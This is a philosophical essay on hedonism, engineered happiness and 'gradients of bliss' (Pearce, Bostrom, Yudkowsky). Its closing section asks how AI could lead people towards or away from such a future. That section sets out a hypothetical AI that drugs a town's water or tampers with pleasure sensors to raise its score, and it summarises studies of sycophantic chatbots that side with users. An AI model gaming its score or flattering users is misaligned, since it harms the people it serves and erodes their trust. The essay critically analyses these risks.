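In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his work on the dangers of AI, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock said they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

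Yudkowsky thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, so the pill, which provides only the joy, can't provide that full value. He also doesn't think beautiful pictures are worth anything on a screen in a locked room, where nobody can enjoy them.

Crisp suggests that we may have learned to prize achievement because other people reward it. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably got more food and more esteem. He thinks the value of pleasure depends less on other people's opinions, since human beings everywhere have sought it. He also asks how much *War and Peace* would matter beside the creation of a universe. His account of why we prize achievement is a reason for some caution about how highly we value it. The comparison with creating a universe is a weaker argument, because something can be small by a god's standards and still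 be worth having in a human life.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that the pill could give people the joy of discovery, because they would look for the accomplishment and find nothing. The manufacturer could fix this by making the pill also create a false belief that the user had discovered something, but then the pill would deceive people.

People can lose contact with reality by being deceived or by being alone, and either can happen without the other. A woman whose friends secretly despise her is deceived despite having plenty of company, and a hermit who spends his days on carpentry need not be deceived about anything. The man in mindless bliss is cut off from everyone, but he has no beliefs about his life that could be false. The unfaithful spouses and imaginary novels that make the experience machine disturbing therefore give little reason to object to his condition, and if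 he is missing something, it is knowledge and company.

How much that matters may depend on what he cares about. A woman trying to find out how her grandfather died in a war would refuse a more comforting, made-up story, even if she were sure to believe it. She wants to know what happened to him, even if she doesn't think the truth will make her own life better. Someone with no such interests, whom nobody needed any longer, might reasonably prefer the bliss.

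Hawkins would refuse the experience machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she thinks wanting to know is part of loving them. A promise that they would be fine would not comfort her much. Because she would want to know even if knowing did her no good, she accepts that her refusal does not refute hedonism. But her view of love suggests that a mother who entered mindless bliss would give up part of her love for her children, however well someone else looked after them.

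Bramble answers objections of this kind with an argument about the dead:

1. If something could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could benefit them after they were dead.
2. Nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh's enormous fame has not made his life any less unfortunate.
3. So nothing can benefit people without affecting their experiences.

Bramble concedes that the second step is not decisive, because posthumous fame might benefit a person very slightly. A bigger problem is that the conclusion gives little support to mindless bliss, since knowing your children and understanding a proof both affect your experience a great deal. To reach hedonism, he also needs the premise that experiences benefit people only through pleasure and pain, which he takes for granted.

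### The drug and the government

In *Brave New World*, a world government breeds and conditions people for their assigned jobs and supplies soma to keep them content. Most citizens have jobs, love affairs and hobbies, so they are in something like mindless bliss only when they take a large dose. Readers who dislike this society often blame the drug for what the government does. The government would still be deciding what people could know and become if it kept them docile with censorship and free concerts instead of soma. Nobody would be oppressing an adult in a free country who knew soma's effects and chose to take it for a weekend, though that might be a poor use of her time.

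Bramble makes the same separation with the example of Tom, a grumpy old man. In 1964 he is stuck at home with an injury while his wife plays the Beatles, whose music he despises. One day he is horrified to find himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the pleasure is good for Tom in one respect, but that his wife may still have been wrong to impose it on him. A hedonist about well-being could likewise say that a drugged population was doing very well but that its government had wronged it.

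Hedonistic utilitarians can't separate the two questions so easily, because they think the right policy is the one that yields the most pleasure. Bramble notes Mill's point that forcing people to do things is unlikely to lead to especially pleasurable outcomes. That is a good argument against forcing people to go to the opera, but a sufficiently powerful drug would work just as well on people who had refused it. Hedonistic utilitarians would therefore have to say that the government should force the drug on them if it added enough to total pleasure.

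Freedom may also be part of what makes a life go well. Yudkowsky cares whether people reach a pleasant state through their own efforts, and he would think less of a future in which someone secretly manipulated them, even if they never found out. Crisp doubts that autonomy is valuable in itself, because its value seems to require free will. If everything we do is determined, he can't see why a person in an experience machine would be less autonomous than the rest of us. But even if physics determines everything we do, a woman who compares two jobs and takes the one that suits her is running her own life in a way that a sedated man is not.

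### Nobody complains

People's contentment is evidence that their condition is good for them only if they would be less content in a worse one. If a drug makes everybody content whatever their lives are like, their contentment is no more evidence about their lives than the reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is evidence about the weather. So a government that drugged its people couldn't show that their lives were good by pointing out that they all seemed content.

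The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood gets the chance to work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery. He has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays. He may be right to stay, but his choice is weak evidence of that. He could at least go and find out about the other lives, whereas the man in mindless bliss can't consider an alternative or act on a doubt, so he would stay even if he had good reason to leave.

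A hedonist can answer that the man's contentment itself makes his life good, and that it doesn't have to be a judgment about his life to do so. We can say that being warm and comfortable is good for a baby even if the baby has never compared its life with other lives.

This reply is fair as long as the man really feels pleasure, which somebody has to check. Bramble quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sometimes denies being angry about doing the dishes. He examines his feelings and sincerely finds no anger, but his wife sees it in his face, and she is usually right. If an alert adult can be wrong about his own feelings, a man who can't reflect at all will be little help in establishing what he feels. His carers would have to rely on brain scans and facial expressions, but the "liking" reactions these detect may occur without any conscious feeling.

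If a faulty batch of the drug made people smile without feeling pleasure, or gave them a craving they could not express, the mistake might go unnoticed for decades. So even a hedonist who sees no value in judgement itself has a reason to wake people from time to time and ask how they feel.

### A week's holiday

Suppose a woman books a single week of mindless bliss. She knows what she is choosing, the drug is safe, her children are with their father, and it wears off without leaving any craving. Most of the objections seem much weaker in this case. People already spend about a third of their lives asleep, mostly without reasoning, achieving anything or knowing what is going on around them, and hardly anyone thinks this is a tragedy. Thought, love and achievement seem to matter to a life as a whole, and a life can have plenty of them without having them every week.

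If the drug stopped her from forming memories, she can't tell us on Monday whether the week was worth it. Socrates made a similar point to Protarchus. She is free to refuse a second week, but she knows little more about it than she did before the first. A drug that let her remember would help her judge, although the memory might also make an ordinary Monday seem duller.

If she books another week every Sunday for the rest of her life, she loses what sleepers keep. This is how the objections apply to her, and to someone who feels equally intense pleasure with a clear head:

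| Objection | One chosen week | A new week every Sunday for life | Intense pleasure with a clear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not think | Little loss, as with sleep | Holds | Does not apply |
| Her pleasure never changes | Hardly matters | Holds only if the drug never varies and repetition removes value | Weaker, because the rest of her life varies |
| She has no achievements, relationships or knowledge | She can return to them | Holds | Applies only if she stops pursuing them |
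| Someone else controls her | Does not apply | She chooses each week, but does not direct her life during it | Does not apply if she chose it |
| She cannot judge or leave | She can leave, but may not remember enough to judge | The same, every Sunday | Mostly disappears, though a very good mood can distort judgement |

Each week is her own choice, so nobody has wronged her. She may still have chosen badly for herself, and a hedonist and a pluralist will disagree about whether she has. They have much less to disagree about in the last column. A scientist who took Yudkowsky's pill at the weekend and returned to a real problem on Monday would not have to give up discovery.

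### When the alternative is agony

These comparisons assume that the person has a reasonably good life to give up. A man in severe, untreatable pain may already be unable to read, work or enjoy anyone's company. Mindless bliss would end his pain, and he would lose very little that he had not already lost. A pluralist who thinks the teacher should refuse the drug could recommend it to this man without changing her theory, because he would lack knowledge and friendship either way. Freud's choice shows that some people in torment can still think and would rather go on thinking, so doctors should not assume that every patient would want the bliss.

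Depression makes the choice harder to assess. If treatment can relieve a patient's misery, she may also get back her work and relationships, and permanent oblivion would be a poor substitute. Severe depression can also convince people that nothing will ever help, so a patient who asked for oblivion might be wrong about her alternatives. She would do better to start with a reversible treatment that left her able to think, because after a month of relief she could reconsider with a clearer mind. If every such treatment had failed, it would be hard to tell her to refuse the bliss for the sake of a life she had no prospect of living.

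## Could life be made much happier while people stay alert?

A patient who must choose between misery and oblivion would be better off with a treatment that raised her mood without dulling her mind. David Pearce wants to offer something like this to everyone, including people who are already well. In the high-baseline future he proposes, feelings would still rise and fall with events, but even a bad day would feel good. That can work only if a pleasant feeling can still signal that something is wrong.

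### Why not stay at the top?

In his mid-teens, before he turned to gradients, Pearce learned that electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system does not wear off (Sosis and Pearce, 2022, *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher*). He concluded that everybody could be happy all the time, but was disappointed to find that nobody else was keen on the method. So he looked for a less direct route that would keep people sensitive to information.

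In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) gives several reasons for preferring gradients to uniform pleasure. One is that an intelligent creature has to tell good news from bad, as with the hot stove. In a 2025 interview on his website, HedWeb, he mentions that rats that haven't eaten for days won't cross an electrified grid to reach food, but will cross it to stimulate their own brains. Creatures in permanent ecstasy would also be bad at sustaining themselves. Their ecstasy isn't about anything, so it gives them no reason to do things like mend a roof, and Pearce expects selection to work against them.

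His other reasons concern what people will accept. Most people feel that if they were turned into hedonium, the bliss would not be theirs, but that a much happier person with their memories and values would still be them. Pearce is not sure how much weight this feeling deserves. He points out that losing their sense of identity during sexual ecstasy rarely makes people complain that it lasts too long.

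None of these reasons shows that uniform bliss would be worse for those who felt it. Intelligence matters to the argument only while somebody has to think, and machines could look after a planet of hedonium that never thinks. Pearce partly accepts this and suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the reachable universe, except for an island or archipelago of minds that live on gradients of bliss. Most of the islanders would presumably mind this no more than people today would mind what happened to a rock on the far side of the moon.

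Pearce's ethical theory doesn't require maximising pleasure either. He is a negative utilitarian, so he thinks preventing suffering comes first and happiness is at most a tiebreaker. He still wants extreme happiness for everyone, because he counts even a twinge of regret that life isn't better as suffering. He also sees an advantage in his theory never obliging anyone to destroy a blissful civilisation to make room for hedonium.

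### Moving the scale

Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, an article about a group that wants to put Pearce's ideas into practice, explains the proposal with a scale on which feelings now run from −50 (tortured despair) to +50 (ecstasy). They could instead run from +50 to +150, so that the worst moment would feel as good as the best one does now. People would still get used to good and bad fortune, but they would return to a higher level of happiness.

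Suppose a woman's feelings can range from −10 to +10. Burning her hand scores −8, an ordinary day +1 and a visit from a friend +4. Adding 9 to each score gives +1, +10 and +13. None of the three feels bad now, though an experience that used to score −10 would still be slightly unpleasant, at −1. The gaps stay the same, so the burn is still 9 points worse than the ordinary day and the visit 3 points better.

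This fails if her brain can't go above 10, because the visit then scores 10, the same as the ordinary day. She would still take her hand off the stove, but opening the door to her friend would make her no happier. In *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss*, an essay extract on Qualia Computing, Pearce acknowledges that our genes currently set such a ceiling, but he expects biotechnology to raise it. If he is wrong, lifting everyone's baseline would narrow the gap between their best moments and their ordinary ones.

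An engineer who could not raise the ceiling could compress the scale instead:

*new score = 5 + (old score ÷ 2)*

This fits the whole range from −10 to +10 between 0 and 10.

| | Now | Add 9 | Add 9, with a ceiling of 10 | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | −8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary day | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Friend's visit | 4 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Compression keeps the order but halves the gaps. The burn is now 4.5 points worse than the ordinary day, and the visit only 1.5 points better.

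Whether she would still bother to see her friend depends partly on how much her mood varies for other reasons, such as the weather or a poor night's sleep. Suppose it varies by up to a point either way. On the old scale, an ordinary day felt like 0 to 2 and a visit like 3 to 5, so the visit always felt better. On the compressed scale, the ranges are 4.5 to 6.5 and 6 to 8. Because they overlap, some visits would feel worse than some ordinary days, and she might slowly lose the habit of inviting anyone. If the engineer also halved the variation in her mood, the visit would always feel better again.

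The engineer also doesn't have to shrink every gap equally. If the burn scored 1, the ordinary day 8 and the visit 10, the burn would be 7 points below the ordinary day and the visit 2 points above it. The brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate systems, so halving the difference in enjoyment might not halve the urge to pick up the phone.

Burns are a harder case, because a warning has to interrupt whatever a person is doing. Paul Brand's leprosy patients ignored lights and buzzers that did not hurt, though a sharp drop in pleasure would at least be a feeling. *Profile* describes children with a genetic condition that prevents them from feeling pain. Most of those with the purest form die young, some from burns. Those who survive can usually notice pain but don't find it very unpleasant, and their parents have to argue them out of touching the stove. A weak signal seems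 much better than none, but worse than ordinary pain at protecting a small child. On a raised scale of pleasure, a burn would have to cause a drop steep enough to get a toddler's attention.

Another worry is that nobody could enjoy pleasure without pain to compare it with. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) criticises Pearce and complains that people who try to maximise pleasure and reduce pain rarely consider what complete success would mean. Pearce considers the argument from contrast the weakest objection to his proposal and also the most popular. He replies in *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce* that if pleasure and pain were inseparable, nobody would suffer from chronic pain or depression. This doesn't prove that lasting pleasure without pain is possible, since brains may be better at sustaining misery than joy. But even if enjoyment depends on contrast, a visit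 at 13 contrasts with a day at 10 as much as a visit at 4 contrasts with a day at 1.

### The woman who didn't need painkillers

Pearce wants scientists to study innately happy people, including the drawbacks of their happiness, and gives Jo Cameron as an example. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, and she took nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards. She had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires. She said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that Scotch bonnet chillies gave her mouth only a "pleasant glow".

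Cameron has a common variant of a gene called *FAAH* and is also missing a stretch of DNA from its neighbour, *FAAH-OUT*. *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son, who is missing the same stretch of DNA but doesn't have the variant, is partly insensitive to pain. The follow-up study *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* found reduced activity in another gene, whose protein removes the body's own opioids.

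It is still uncertain whether these genes explain her condition. *Profile* reports that a search of the UK Biobank, a large health database, found a few other people with the same pattern, none of them unusually resistant to pain. Drugs that block the *FAAH* enzyme have also done badly in trials. One failed to relieve arthritis pain, and in 2016 another killed one participant and put five in hospital, though American regulators concluded that the problem was specific to that drug.

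Even if the genes do explain Cameron's case, most differences in mood probably have more complicated causes. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a manifesto that follows Pearce's original, attributes 40–50% of the variation in people's well-being to inheritance, spread over thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Changing that many variants would be much harder than changing one gene.

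Astral Codex Ten calls Cameron "totally fine and normal" except that she doesn't suffer. She worked as a special education teacher and had a reputation for patience with very difficult pupils. She has married twice, goes on political protests and cries at sad films. Her life is evidence that people don't need misery to be kind or active.

The medical report describes several problems. Cameron often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning. Arthritis had severely damaged her hip and deformed her thumb, but she felt no pain to warn her to seek help. She said that her wounds left little or no scarring, but doctors found multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She also forgets words mid-sentence and where she has put her keys.

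These injuries are not quite evidence against Pearce's proposal, because Cameron has lost much of the signal that he wants to keep and move upwards. A burn causes a sudden drop from 10 to 1 for the woman on the raised scale, but often seems to cause no drop at all for Cameron. For the same reason, her case can't show that his version would work. Her questionnaire scores also don't show that she feels much better than other people do on a good day, because they measure symptoms, and a person can have no symptoms of anxiety or depression without being in bliss. Habib and colleagues do describe her as happy and optimistic.

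### When a good mood becomes a risk

Psychiatrists call people "hyperthymic" if they are cheerful, energetic and confident for most of their lives. According to Pearce's essay on Qualia Computing, other people think hyperthymic people are unrealistically optimistic, while hyperthymic people find everyone else unreasonably gloomy. People with severe depression may think both groups are deluded.

Hypomania is an episode rather than a temperament, and it lasts several days or more. The person has an unusually high or irritable mood and a lot of energy, sleeps little, talks fast and may spend money they don't have. Some episodes turn into full mania, and people who have hypomanic episodes often become severely depressed at other times. The psychologist June Gruber argued in *Can Feeling Too Good Be Bad?* (2011) that people prone to mania keep feeling positive emotions in situations where those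 emotions don't fit.

On the invented scale, a hypomanic person might score 9 both after a promotion and after emptying the family's savings account. The danger comes more from the lack of difference between the two scores than from how high they are. This supports Pearce's distinction between gradients and uniform bliss, but it also shows how his project could go wrong, because a treatment meant to raise the whole scale might also flatten it. The patient would feel marvellous and would probably be the last to suspect a problem, so doctors would have to check whether bad news still lowered her mood.

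*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay sympathetic to engineered happiness, describes a similar danger. Mania, stimulant addiction and brain stimulation can all make people excessively interested in a few rewarding activities, so that they neglect everything else they care about. The essay also cites a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens that suggests a way to reduce this risk. Feeling good went with high energy in about 30% of people, with low energy in another 30%, and with neither in the rest. So people can feel very good without being wound up, and a raised baseline of happiness could be calm.

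If a high baseline is so compatible with an active life, it seems odd that evolution didn't give us one. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg recommended asking this kind of question about any proposed enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Sometimes the change has a hidden drawback. In other cases the drawback no longer exists, or evolution was never selecting for what we want. Pearce thinks that happy, unworried creatures on the African savannah "typically got outbred or eaten or both". Predators threaten us less now, and we may care more about being happy than about having as many descendants as possible. But hot stoves can still injure us, and Cameron's burns suggest that some of the old drawbacks remain.

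### Something to do all day

People whose usual mood is high still need something to do, and technology advanced enough to raise everyone's mood might also do everyone's work. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores this problem by imagining a "solved world" in which machines can meet every practical need and people can reshape their bodies and minds at will.

The problem goes beyond losing paid work. People without jobs can still exercise, study, furnish their homes and bring up children. But if a pill keeps a man fit, an implant teaches him Greek and a machine can predict which sofa he will like, he no longer has a practical reason to run, study or shop. A robot might even calm his baby better than he can.

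Bostrom's answer combines several kinds of value. The first is pleasure, which he takes seriously as a very large good even on its own. Mindless bliss could supply that pleasure, but it could also be part of a rich experience, such as following a beautiful proof or appreciating a landscape. A drug might in principle supply such an experience too. People could also be active, playing music or dancing for its own sake.

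Purpose is harder to supply, because an activity has a purpose only if something depends on it. Bostrom thinks people could create purposes artificially. A climber who sets herself the goal of reaching a summit on foot has a real reason to train, even if a machine could fly her there, because flying wouldn't achieve her goal. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her birthday, no machine can do it for him.

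In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argued that games would be all that was left to do in a utopia. At the end of the book, however, his hero has a vision of utopians who decide that a life of mere games is not worth living. They persuade themselves that their carpentry and science are real work.

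Their unhappiness is a serious objection to artificial purposes. Few people today think a marathon is pointless because a bus is faster, but most runners also have children, patients or customers who need them, whether or not they choose to be needed. A climber in utopia might face only obstacles she had chosen. If she could edit her own mind, she could also delete her wish to reach the summit as soon as her legs hurt.

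The grandson's purpose is less vulnerable because it depends on what somebody else wants. It would survive as long as people kept caring about one another's efforts, and a higher baseline of happiness gives them no reason to stop. Bostrom's answer is therefore more convincing for a society than for an isolated individual with many puzzles to solve.

### Better problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, is about what would make a very long future worth living. He wrote it partly in response to George Orwell's complaint that nobody would want to live in the utopias writers describe. Yudkowsky thinks these utopias are dull because the writers only removed problems, when they should have supplied better ones to solve.

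Yudkowsky also thinks that people need novelty, and that variety alone is not enough. He wants them to keep meeting challenges that change how they think. His example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer, living as software, alters his own mind so that he loves carving table legs. Peer has made more than 160,000 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Each leg is new, but he has long since stopped learning anything that would change how he thinks.

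Peer isn't bored, so boredom can't be the reason. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that a person who lived long enough would run out of things to care about. His example was a character from a play who at 342 has become frozen and indifferent. Pearce answers such worries by saying that the right stimulation makes boredom "neurochemically impossible". He sees boredom as one more unpleasant feeling that we could do without.

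Yudkowsky defends boredom as part of what humans value. A mind without it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which is how the looped marriage proposal could replace a marriage. Boredom does prevent this, but a preference for variety could also prevent it without the feeling of being bored. Pearce also observes that drugs that act on the dopamine system tend to increase exploration, so people with a higher baseline might look for more novelty.

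Fun Theory may be too closely modelled on people who like hard problems. A retired man who has tended the same garden for thirty years, with the same friend for company, might not want a more demanding garden. Yudkowsky could reply that gardens and friends are much more complex than table legs and keep surprising people, but the man might enjoy the garden mainly because he knows it so well. Some loss of novelty is also a normal part of life. Babies learn that objects still exist when out of sight and that other people have thoughts, and nothing they discover as adults is likely to be as new.

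### Grief and fear that fit

Cameron went back to work the day after the funeral of her first husband, who had killed himself. "I'm not being cold!", she says in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Horrible things happen, and when you can't help one person any more, she says, you have to help everyone else. This is admirable, but many people would still feel that something was missing.

One explanation for their unease is that emotions can fit or fail to fit what they are about. Fear fits a charging bull but not a photograph of one, and grief fits the death of someone we love. If so, a widow who feels fine has failed to respond to what has happened, just as someone with a false belief has failed to see what is true. This could be a loss even if her calm made her more helpful to others.

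The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) against confusing whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is right to feel it. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh. Likewise, grief could fit a death perfectly and still be worth preventing. So the critic needs to show that feeling the pain is itself good for the widow, or that she can't love her husband without it.

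Pearce compares the end of suffering to the introduction of anaesthetics, which were briefly controversial but which nobody now wants to give up. Surgeons aim to prevent all suffering during an operation, and he thinks we should aim for the same in the rest of life. He told Sosis that people defend suffering mainly because they are used to it and have had to make the best of it.

The comparison is persuasive for toothache, which is only about the tooth, but less so for grief. A patient misses nothing important by being unconscious during appendix surgery, but a son who was unconscious while his mother was dying would miss the chance to be with her.

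Pearce also says that raising people's baseline need not change their values or relationships. A death could still cause a steep fall in mood. If losing her husband scores −10 for the woman in the example, it scores 0 on the compressed scale, which is not unpleasant but is still lower than anything else that could happen to her. In Pearce's own version, the loss would have to be pleasant, which is much stranger. People can enjoy being sad, as they do at tragic films, but there the audience knows that nobody has died.

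If she kept his letters, talked to her children about him and wished on their wedding days that he had been there, it would be hard to say that she did not love him, however she felt from minute to minute. But the size of the gap matters for love as well as for burns. If the fall was so slight that she stopped thinking about him, the treatment would have changed what she cared about, and so would have failed by Pearce's own standard.

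HedWeb's 2026 manifesto allows more room for sorrow than Pearce does. It accepts that there are serious arguments for grief, longing and melancholy as parts of a valuable life, but says they give no reason to preserve clinical depression or chronic pain. That seems right. A widow's grief can be fitting for months or years, but that doesn't make it good that some people wake up in despair for no reason.

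Fear is easier to give up than grief, because most of its value comes from preventing harm. Cameron's calm probably helped her after the car accident, but fear helps prevent accidents by making many drivers slow down. If a drop in happiness from 10 to 6 made them brake just as quickly, few people would miss the fear.

### How much happier, and how much sadness

Pearce would accept a higher baseline and less sadness than the other authors here. He wants nobody to feel worse than neutral, and expects our descendants' lowest moods to be richer than our best moments. He sees no natural stopping point above that, and asks in the HedWeb interview whether anyone given the choice would rather be "a hedonic billionaire or a hedonic trillionaire". Our descendants' peaks would rise with the baseline, and sadness would remain only as a dip in a mood that was still wonderful.

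The 2026 manifesto describes a person whose baseline happiness is perhaps twice today's average and who has much less capacity to suffer than we do, but who is still fully engaged with ideas, relationships and creative work. On the invented scale, doubling an ordinary day would move it from +1 to +2, a pleasant improvement but far short of heaven.

Bostrom doesn't specify how much pleasure people should have. He could accept extremely intense pleasure as long as people also had rich experiences, activities and purposes. None of these requires pain, but a purpose that matters to someone can fail, and a climber who was just as happy to turn back as to reach the top would not have much of a purpose. His utopians would therefore need at least some capacity for disappointment, though this could be one of the dips in happiness that Pearce describes.

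Yudkowsky would leave the most room for sadness. He wants to get rid of pain that breaks people or pointlessly grinds them down, but is much less sure about removing the rest. He also wants life to keep getting better, which is a reason not to start at maximum pleasure. In the future he describes, the great pleasures would come from solving hard problems and from other people, and they would grow as people did.

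Yudkowsky might begin by moving the burn from −8 to −3 on the invented scale and leaving the ordinary day and the friend's visit nearly where they are. Pearce would not object to this first step, since he cares most about the worst suffering. The change doesn't require a higher maximum, and it preserves most of the differences between experiences. After living that way for twenty years, people could decide whether to raise the ordinary day to 3 or 5. If the treatment was reversible, they could try it for a year and ask their friends whether they had changed.

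## How could AI lead towards or away from such a future?

People who try a higher baseline for a year and then ask their friends about it are deciding for themselves, and they can change their minds. AI could take that decision away from them. Someone might give a powerful system a badly chosen goal. Companies might train their products to please people a little more every year and end up with a result nobody intended. Or people who control very capable AI might deliberately bring about a pleasure-maximising future, or permanently prevent one.

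### Why drugging people could score best

Suppose engineers want an AI to make a town happy, and they score it by the average of sensor estimates of each resident's pleasure, from 0 to 10. The average is now 5. Better housing and shorter working hours would raise it to 6 over ten years, while a drug in the water supply would raise it to 9.8 within a week. The drug would take away the residents' memories, friendships and any say in the matter, but the score doesn't measure these losses. A system that searched widely for the plan with the highest score would therefore choose the drug. The engineers could deduct points for drugs, but then electrodes might score best, and they would have to keep identifying and forbidding new methods before the system found them.

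If an AI system scored plans by using sensors to measure pleasure, the plan with the highest score might not involve pleasure at all. The system could tamper with the sensors, or find a chemical that triggered them without making anybody feel anything. Even a hedonist who would welcome a drug that caused real pleasure would therefore have a reason to distrust the score.

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, thinks pleasure would be the wrong goal for an AI even if the AI pursued it faithfully. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) describes an argument he uses on people who want a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to maximise pleasure. He asks them to imagine a device that would give them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. Its makers would then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody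 could ever interfere. Most people decline the offer, because they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love succeed.

People can be wrong about their own desires, so Muehlhauser then turns to the brain. Wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, so an animal can want something it has never enjoyed. In one experiment, rats had never been short of salt, and so had never found an intensely salty dose pleasant. They wanted it the first time they encountered it while deprived of salt. Muehlhauser concludes that people desire more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximise pleasure would not be enough to make it act in our interests.

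The neuroscience supports this argument less than it seems to. The wanting that dopamine produces is an urge, and the Parkinson's patients whose drugs gave them an urge to gamble would not be grateful to an AI that satisfied it. One reader of the essay suggested that the device could stimulate wanting as well as liking. Another asked who argues that an AI should maximise pleasure because pleasure is all that people desire. Hedonists such as Rawlette do not, since they think pleasure is good regardless of what people desire. Muehlhauser's argument works best against a designer who intends to give people what they want and assumes that this must be pleasure.

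Readers also doubted the experience machine thought experiment. One suspected that the word "machine" makes people picture something like a morphine pump. Another thought that what people say they would do is nearly worthless as evidence, and that almost everyone would use an experience machine if they were easy to get.

The story of the badly chosen goal is also out of date in one respect. Developers now train chatbots on large amounts of text and then on judgements of their replies, rather than programming them to "maximise pleasure". The resulting systems can explain why someone who asks for a happier town doesn't want drugs put in the water. But a system that can explain what people mean may still act differently, because its behaviour depends on what its training rewarded. If the training rewarded whatever people liked at the moment, a milder version of the old problem remains.

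### What pleases now and what pleases later

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. The chatbot could tell him he was right, or ask him how his sister saw it. The ratings below are invented.

| Reply | His rating now | His rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Takes his side | 9 | 4, because they are still not speaking |
| Asks about her side | 6 | 7, because they have made up |

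Developers who train on immediate ratings will get more replies that take his side, because he first rates that reply 9 and the other 6. Simply adding his later ratings would not help, because both replies then total 13. Developers would have to give the later rating more weight, on the ground that by then he knows how the advice turned out.

Chatbots tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

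The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. After eight rounds, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

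These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the experiment compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral one. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint quotes the critical chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from people becoming defensive, or giving in, when a chatbot criticised them. The experiment also measured only what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised.

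Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, but their general mood was no better. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

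### Company that people want more and like less

Some people use chatbots as companions rather than advisers. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use before and after the four weeks.

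Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but since every participant used a chatbot, we can't tell whether the chatbots or the time of year caused the drop.

A smaller trial had a better comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.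 With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest harm or benefit. A larger body of survey data in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links companion use to less in-person contact and, through that, to slightly lower well-being, but the link is weak and the study was not an experiment.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for friendship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging.

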